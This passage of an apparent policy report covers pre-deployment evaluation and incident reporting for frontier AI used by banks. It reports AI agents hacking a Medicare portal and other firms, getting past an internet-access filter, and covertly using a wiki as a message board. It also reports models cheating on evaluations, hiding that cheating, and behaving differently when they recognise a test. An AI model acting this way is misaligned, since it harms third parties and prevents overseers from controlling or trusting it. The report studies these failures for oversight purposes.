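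*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the attorneys general's letter to Congress with the actions of the federal banking agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The developer oversight sought in the letter would not directly fill that gap, because banks would still lack guidance on how to validate an agent.

Mehta's proposal borrows most from financial regulation. In the first of its two layers, company staff, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to a group of specialists. The specialists follow plans agreed beforehand, which can include cutting a system off from the network or withdrawing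 access to it. The most severe cases go to the National Security Council.

The coordinator also looks for patterns that no single company could see. For example, it would raise an alarm if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more laboratories within one reporting period. Bank supervisors do something similar when they notice that several banks hold the same risky asset.

The second layer decides how strictly a laboratory must control each model. Besides the count of testing hours, Mehta uses a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and an estimate of how much damage it could do:

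$$\text{ECAR}(m) = C(m) \times A(m) \times R(m)$$

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. *C* is the effective computing power used to train model *m*, *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous model for *A* and the most widely deployed model for *R*. If a laboratory connected a model to more systems and *R* rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the score would triple even though the model had not changed. This addresses Hacker and colleagues' complaint that a threshold based on training computation does not account for who depends on a model.

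A worse score brings stronger controls, such as limits on the tools a model may use, slower deployment, compulsory audits and independent evaluation. Recent measurements set the normal level of control. If a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance, the controls tighten at once. They also tighten for the whole sector when capabilities are rising unusually fast, much as banking rules can require banks to hold more capital during a credit boom.

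Mehta would create a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", which would face the strictest requirements. Despite its name, the tier differs from the narrower rule because it is for laboratories whose failure would harm the AI ecosystem, whether or not they have bank customers. The proposal would begin as a voluntary pilot. It covers models that laboratories use internally and leaves released products to a possible second phase. Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports and that CAISI could do the technical work, but neither can currently force a company to report or comply.

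The paper includes no experiment, and Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors have no accounts against which to check a model's safety, as they do for a bank's capital. Nobody has a tool for stopping the spread of a misaligned system that is equivalent to central bank lending in a panic. Precise-looking scores could therefore give false assurance. A bank supervisor could still borrow the idea of strengthening controls as a model's reach grows, without adopting the formula.

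A proposal for Nigeria comes closer to a finance-specific test before deployment. In March 2026 the Central Bank of Nigeria ordered banks, payment companies and other regulated institutions to install automated systems against money laundering. It requires annual audits once the systems are running but does not specify what tests they must pass before an institution buys them. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) propose that the central bank require an evaluation report for any AI that detects fraud or screens customer messages. The report would show how often the system flags genuine messages, how often it refuses to help with fraud, and how the results change when it receives instructions suited to Nigeria.

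One proposal has three tiers of testing. The lowest covers only accuracy on local messages. The middle tier adds attempts to make the model write fraudulent material, and the highest adds independent verification. The central bank could require the highest tier for fraud detection and the lowest for less risky uses.

The researchers tested six commercial models with 150 messages to classify and 160 prompts designed to produce fraudulent material. Without extra instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8% of the legitimate messages as suspicious or fraudulent. It still flagged 48.5% after the researchers named Nigerian institutions and explained how to judge the messages. Mistral Small produced usable fraud material for 99.4% of the prompts, but a general safety instruction cut this to 3.1%. The tests cost less than $2.50 in API fees.

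The researchers wrote the legitimate messages, basing them on real bank alerts, and a single person scored the fraud material. None of the six models is at the frontier of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models a large bank would buy now. Still, the exercise shows that a cheap test built for one financial task can find errors that general safety benchmarks miss. It also shows that a customer's instructions can change a result completely, which makes it harder for an official to pass or fail a model before knowing how a bank will use it.

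This proposal depends on the task and covers small institutions as well as large ones. An institution would also need the report to meet its own compliance obligations. A developer could offer an untested model without breaking the law, though it would lose the customer.

The European Union's AI Act already provides for a binding test of AI systems that judge people's creditworthiness. It classes them as high-risk, and providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. An amendment this year postponed this duty until December 2027. Providers will generally do the assessment themselves. Uduimoh and colleagues point out that the Act excludes fraud detection from the high-risk category. The duty will not depend on the size of the bank, and it will not cover a model just because a bank uses it to make payments or write code.

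An American proposal sets out what an independent test might require. In *Ensuring Responsible AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Schwartz, 2025), the Center for the Study of Financial Market Evolution (CSFME) proposes that Federal Reserve examiners apply four conditions to AI in the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The conditions, which come from an article by two Duke University professors, are that outsiders with no financial interest test the model, that they can obtain its code and data, that the results are public, and that users can understand how the model reaches each result.

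A frontier model could meet the first condition and, with some redactions, the third. The second would be hard to meet because developers guard their training data, although Schwartz allows testers to work under restrictions when data is sensitive. If officials enforced the fourth strictly, they would exclude today's frontier models, since nobody can fully explain how one arrives at a particular answer. Schwartz was writing about a bank's own capital models. Regulators have another protection there, because a bank must use the standard calculation if it gives a higher capital requirement. A bank has no equivalent fallback when an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account.

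### How far existing powers reach

A government that favoured the narrower rule might try to introduce it without a new law. Most existing powers over suppliers let officials examine a company only once institutions depend on it. The powers that allow officials to object in advance apply to the institution rather than the supplier.

| Route | Reach over a model developer | When officials can act |
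|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Only after the Treasury designates it | After designation, though the supplier must test changes itself |
| EU oversight under DORA | Only after designation as critical | Afterwards |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Covers certain services it performs for a bank | Afterwards |
| US designation of non-bank financial companies | None, unless its business is mainly financial | Afterwards |
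| US notice of changes at designated clearing and payment systems | Indirect, through the system that uses the model | Before the change |

In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England and the FCA can then make rules for the supplier's services to financial firms, investigate the supplier, and restrict those services if it breaks the rules. Under the rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must assess and test changes to a critical service before it makes them. If the Treasury designated a model developer, the developer would have to test an important update before banks received it. But the developer would run the test itself, and a new developer could make its first sale to a bank without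 a test, because no institution would yet depend on it.

The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

The EU has gone further. In November 2025 its three financial supervisory authorities published the first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA. The list named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. It gives the authorities some view of frontier models, since banks can rent Anthropic's models through those clouds. The authorities can demand information from a listed supplier, inspect it and make recommendations. They can fine it for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not simply for rejecting a recommendation.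 As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier's service.

DORA also sets a precedent for making access to EU financial firms conditional on something the supplier does. If the authorities designate a supplier from outside the EU as critical, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months. A future law could require an evaluation in the same way, enforced through the customers, although DORA's condition applies only after a supplier has become critical.

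Since 1962, the Bank Service Company Act has let American bank supervisors regulate and examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistics and similar functions. An AI system that prepares account statements would probably qualify, but the law applies less clearly to a model that searches the bank's code for flaws. The bank must notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first, so the model may already be in use when the supervisor is notified.

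The Financial Stability Oversight Council offers a weaker route. It can place a non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but only if at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets comes from financial activities. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to all kinds of customers and would not qualify. The council has designated four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, but none was still designated by the end of 2018. MetLife won its release in court. To show how designation changes with politics, Mehta notes that the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

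The council's other power, to designate clearing houses and payment systems, underlies the most useful precedent in American law. The operator of a designated system must give its supervisor 60 days' notice of any change to its rules or operations that could materially affect its risks. The supervisor can object, or take up to 60 more days to review the change if it raises novel or complex issues. If it does neither, the operator may go ahead. A clearing house that wanted to use a frontier model to help set the collateral its members must post would probably have to give this notice. Its supervisor could then ask for test results before the model affected the market. The developer would have no duty to provide them, but it would lose the customer if it refused.

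Bank supervisors could try something similar with guidance. In November 2021 the OCC told national banks to obtain its written non-objection before starting certain cryptocurrency business. The OCC could require the same before a large bank connected a frontier model to its payments, without new legislation from Congress. But it withdrew the cryptocurrency requirement in March 2025 under new leadership, so a developer or bank that disliked such a condition could wait for the next administration to drop it.

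### Where to draw the line

Small banks, insurers and investment funds can buy the same models as the institutions on the official lists, so opponents can reasonably call the distinction arbitrary. Under the Basel method, a bank needs a score of 130 to qualify as globally important, and one that scores 129 is left out even if it uses the same software for the same work as a bank that qualifies.

They can also point out that official lists leave out some banks whose failure is dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the FSB's list when it collapsed in March 2023, but American authorities still judged that its failure threatened the financial system and protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. AI did not cause the collapse. But if one medium-sized bank can require such a rescue, a hundred small banks that suffer the same software failure on the same day might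 too.

Supporters reply that the burden should match the possible damage, a principle known as proportionality. Financial law already uses many such thresholds, for example to decide which banks must hold extra capital. Mehta similarly wants to spare small developers and open-source projects. A threshold will treat some similar banks differently, but it is still useful to start with the banks whose failure would do the most harm.

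Smaller banks might also benefit without having to comply. If a developer had to fix a model before selling it to HSBC, it would have little reason to maintain a worse version for everyone else. Evaluators could publish which version had passed, and a small bank could choose to wait for it. This benefit would disappear if the developer built a special version for listed institutions, or if the result remained secret.

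Proportionality is more convincing when the danger is one institution failing than when it is many institutions sharing a flaw, because a shared flaw makes the number of users matter as well as their size. Lawmakers could extend the condition to any model that enough smaller institutions depend on. When European supervisors designate suppliers under DORA, they already consider how widely financial firms rely on a supplier and how many of those firms are systemically important. They can count the firms in the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires. American supervisors have only the notices that banks file under the 1962 Act, which cover a limited set of services and may not identify a model inside a vendor's product.

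## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they are costly

A binding test is harder to justify if developers already hold back dangerous models without one. A promise to hold back requires no sacrifice until a developer has a model it wants to sell and a reason not to sell it. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases in which keeping the promise would have meant delay, lost customers or embarrassment for the company. In each case, it also matters who found the problem, who decided what to do about it, and whether an outsider could have known if the company had decided otherwise.

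### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), covered the case where a model needed the company's ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights against thieves other than states, and Anthropic could not yet meet it. If another model in training became as capable, the policy said "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic would also replace a model already on sale with a weaker one if it could not protect the original, even with temporary measures.

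Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release, but only in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk.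 It will then delay until its own protection is as good. The appendix contains no promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when waiting would hurt Anthropic most.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protection, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and security measures that a company might be unable to achieve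 alone.

This case strongly supports the argument for binding evaluation. Anthropic had made one of the clearest voluntary promises in the industry, and it withdrew that promise because of the competitive pressure that supporters of binding evaluation say only a common rule can remove. In its new policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers.

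Whether Anthropic broke its word is less clear. The 2025 policy let the board change the rules, and Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But many people had thought the promise was firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him this more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

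Parts of the policy did hold, so that last conclusion goes too far. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and says it built them because of the policy. By its own account, it could do this at reasonable cost. The policy therefore worked while compliance was affordable, but Anthropic replaced the stricter parts before they came due. According to Anthropic's page on the policy's history, an April update also made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Customers cannot rely on this, because it does not commit the company to pausing.

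An outsider could see everything important about the policy change. Anthropic's managers found the problem, and its board decided after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The old and new texts are both public. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, because the company runs and interprets the tests.

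Two details matter to a bank that relies on the policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but the February 2026 version allows it to publish them on the same day. The new table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no separate entry for cyberattack. Anthropic held Mythos back in April because of its hacking ability, but this seems to have been a fresh decision rather than one its written policy required. The decision is therefore poor evidence that written commitments work, though it may reassure someone who trusts the company's judgement.

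### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

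The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, was more troubled by the agent's persistence. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

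| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
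| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the system's owner. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

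The explanation is plausible. OpenAI was searching billions of evaluation and training runs, and a company that warns a government about a break-in and then has to withdraw the claim will look foolish. OpenAI also deserves credit for searching. The search began after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations as a result.

The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass word of the breach from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

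OpenAI found this problem and decided when to report it, and outsiders would probably never have known if the company had kept quiet. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. A bank in the agency's position would be no better able to detect the break-in, and DORA's reporting duty would not help because a bank cannot report a break-in it has not noticed.

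ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting, and conceded that they now decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that Albanese announced on 10 November that Australia would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator. The regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose heavy penalties. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The recommendation behind the reporting duty was only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

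### The pauses and the shelved release

The best evidence for voluntary restraint comes from August and September 2026, when both companies stopped work that they wanted to do.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

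OpenAI also put limits on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI stopped again later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within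 its authorised scope.

| Decision | Who found the problem | Who decided | Could an outsider have known if the company had gone ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | OpenAI, though UK AISI also tested the model before release | OpenAI | Largely, because users can try the forbidden requests |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI and Hugging Face, the victim of the attack that preceded it | OpenAI | Hardly, because training takes place inside the company |
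| Anthropic's pause | Apparently Anthropic, from a review of its own records | Anthropic | Hardly |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hardly, unless an agent attacked somebody who noticed |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | Perhaps after release, from the model's behaviour or from test results the company had to report |

The shelved release is the most impressive of these decisions because OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished product, competitors with strong models, and a test result that few people outside the company could have seen. The fault OpenAI found would matter to a bank, since an agent that exceeds its authority in a payments department can do immediate damage. If OpenAI had released the model in Europe anyway, the AI Office should have received the relevant test results, but under binding law rather than a voluntary commitment.

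The limits on Astra cost OpenAI less, because it could still sell the model for everything else. The August pause was also a fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI began to roll out Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Anthropic had slowed some of its own work at about the same time, so neither company slowed down while its main competitor continued at full speed. The pauses also followed breaches that had already become public. They are good evidence that a laboratory will accept some delay when a problem is public, and weaker evidence that it will do so when only its staff know of the problem.

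Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. They could see a worrying result before managers decided how to respond, which would change the answer in several rows of the table. But the pledge only matters if the evaluators can see internal models as well as finished products, and can tell someone outside the company when they disagree with a decision.

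Both companies later agreed under the White House Accord to hire an outside auditor, but doing so would not fulfil this pledge, because an auditor who checks the controls may never learn about a release that managers argued over for a week.

### Restraint that failed is harder to see

Companies have a reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety, because the announcement reassures customers and officials, but they have a reason to stay silent when they notice a danger and go ahead anyway. The public therefore sees a selected sample of decisions, which probably makes companies look more cautious than they are.

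Suppose laboratories show restraint in a share *r* of the difficult cases. Let *a* be the chance that the public learns of a case in which they held back, and *b* the chance that it learns of one in which they did not. The share of known cases that show restraint is then

$$\frac{r\,a}{r\,a + (1-r)\,b}$$

Suppose laboratories showed restraint in 10 of 20 cases, and the public heard about 90% of the cases with restraint and 10% of those without. It would know of nine cases with restraint and one without, so laboratories would seem to hold back 90% of the time when they did so only half the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates at which the public hears about each kind of case. The public could also underestimate restraint, since a laboratory may drop a dangerous project without telling anyone, while reporters pursue every scandal.

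Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI had known for weeks without disclosing it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). After reporters published the story, the company acknowledged the incident and said that more transparency was needed (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Outsiders learned of the incident before OpenAI disclosed it, partly because the agents had left their messages on somebody else's website.

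Anthropic's failures were less visible. Its models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that two of the intrusions went undetected at the time, one involving stolen data and the other planted malware. Anthropic discovered the break-ins months later, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about such failures only because the developers chose to reveal them. This slightly overstates the case, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack on its own systems before OpenAI had traced it. Both support a bill that would license independent verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the idea.

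A company may also fail to find its own incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether the search was thorough.

A breach reported to a government may still be kept from the public. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to repair the system, but an official who shares responsibility for a breach can also have his own reasons to keep it quiet. A reporting duty therefore works better if the reports also go to someone without such reasons.

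### A record that could settle the dispute

The dispute would be easier to resolve if each developer kept a log of every occasion on which a model crossed a threshold, failed an important safety test or escaped its limits. Each entry would give the date of discovery, what the company's policy required on that day, what the company did, and when it told the people affected. It would also record any policy changes in the preceding months, because a company can avoid breaking a difficult commitment by rewriting it beforehand.

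Anthropic already publishes part of such a record. Its policy page lists every version since 2023, including four updates between April and July 2026. Two of these revised danger thresholds, one for biological and chemical weapons and one for automated research, both to "better track the threat model of concern". In 2024 the company also admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that haste had lowered their quality. Readers cannot tell, even from the whole history, whether such a change reflects better science or convenience.

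Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, add to this record by covering missed goals and changes in its safeguards. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that competitors already impose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. But the company writes the reports itself, and a full outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases. A third party's yearly check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a decision without assessing whether it was sensible.

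An outside auditor would therefore have to check the log for missing entries as well as false ones. The best way is to choose some training runs at random, search their raw records for incidents and see whether each one appears in the log. No auditor could repeat OpenAI's own search, which the company said in October covered about 50 petabytes of data, used some 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. But a random sample would be enough to catch a company that regularly left incidents out. The auditor would also need to keep some findings secret, at least until the owners of the affected systems had repaired them.

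The most informative entries in the log would be cases where a competitor was selling a similar model, or was about to, and nobody outside the developer yet knew of the problem. If developers usually waited in such cases, the argument that only law can make them wait would be much weaker. A bank would have little reason to rely on their promises if they usually released the model anyway, or moved the threshold shortly before reaching it. There may be very few such cases so far, and a log without any would not settle the question.

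## What an evaluation before deployment can tell a bank

If a law lets an official stop a sale because of a test result, the developer will challenge any result that costs it the business of every large bank. A bank may treat a pass as permission to rely on the model. Both need to know what the testers did and what conclusions the result supports. UK AISI has published enough about its work on Claude Mythos Preview for readers to follow one evaluation from start to finish.

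### From access to verdict

The institute needs the developer's consent to test a model. It tested Mythos Preview before release, but it cannot count on the same access to later models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

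The testers then choose a configuration, which often differs from the one customers buy. UK AISI has explained that it normally runs its cyber tests with the developer's filters off and internet access on, because it wants to measure the most a model can do.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a single system and find a hidden string of characters. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The harder kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the range contains around 20 machines, and the model has to move from one to the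 next until it reaches a protected database.

Mythos Preview completed the whole range in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each of Mythos Preview's attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $12,500 at the model's list prices. A serious criminal group could easily pay that amount.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. AISI did not pass or fail the model, but it shares its findings with the developers, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

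The range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A large bank has staff and software that constantly watch for intruders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get past them. The result may be more relevant to the bank's smaller suppliers, whose networks are more likely to resemble the range.

The test also measured what the model can do when told to attack. A bank that wants a programming assistant needs to know what the model does when nobody asks for an attack, which requires a different test. AISI has begun to run such tests, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

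A month after the first results, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, 3 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement was probably real.

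If a law had barred the sale of any model that completed the first range in at least half of its attempts, Mythos Preview would have passed in April and failed in May, under the same name. A model with a true success rate of 60% would still pass a ten-attempt test by chance about one time in six. More attempts would make this less likely, but each one takes time and money.

### How to score a model that cheats

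METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran into a different difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

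METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

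A bank that wants software written properly would count a cheating attempt as a failure, because it did not get what it asked for. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so this can understate its ability. Someone worried about attackers might count the attempt as a success, since an attacker does not care whether a method was allowed. That can overstate the model's ability, because a bug in a test may have no equivalent in a real system. Discarding cheating attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

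A statute with a threshold of, say, 40 hours would therefore need a rule for scoring cheats, and the rule would decide the outcome.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had a legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

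UK AISI has since found attempted cheating in every model it tested for this behavior. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% of 475 test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and it found no clear link between cheating and capability.

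Testers cannot rely on asking models whether they cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore reads the transcripts by hand and uses another AI model to search them. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It says this checking slows its work and may become less effective as models improve.

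### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators may learn little about how a model will behave after deployment if it behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and they can study it without assuming that the model is conscious.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. In tests, the share of cases with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that the training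 increased this ability, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

Research disagrees about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to suppress signs that it recognised a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models, where adding or removing statements about being in a test changed their answers little or not at all. Both findings could be true of different models. A model may also recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning, so counting such statements gives only a minimum for how often models recognise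 tests.

A test of one of the newest models adds support to the first finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task that tempted it to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

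Anthropic's own figures also rose. Its reviewers linked internal signs that the model recognized a test to a concrete choice the model made in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company did not estimate whether these choices made the model look better or worse. A bank cannot correct for their effect without that estimate.

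AI models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In a study published in November, OpenAI compared six models' performance on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, its programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. A cautious buyer who marked these results down, assuming that models behave better in tests, would have made them a less accurate guide to real use.

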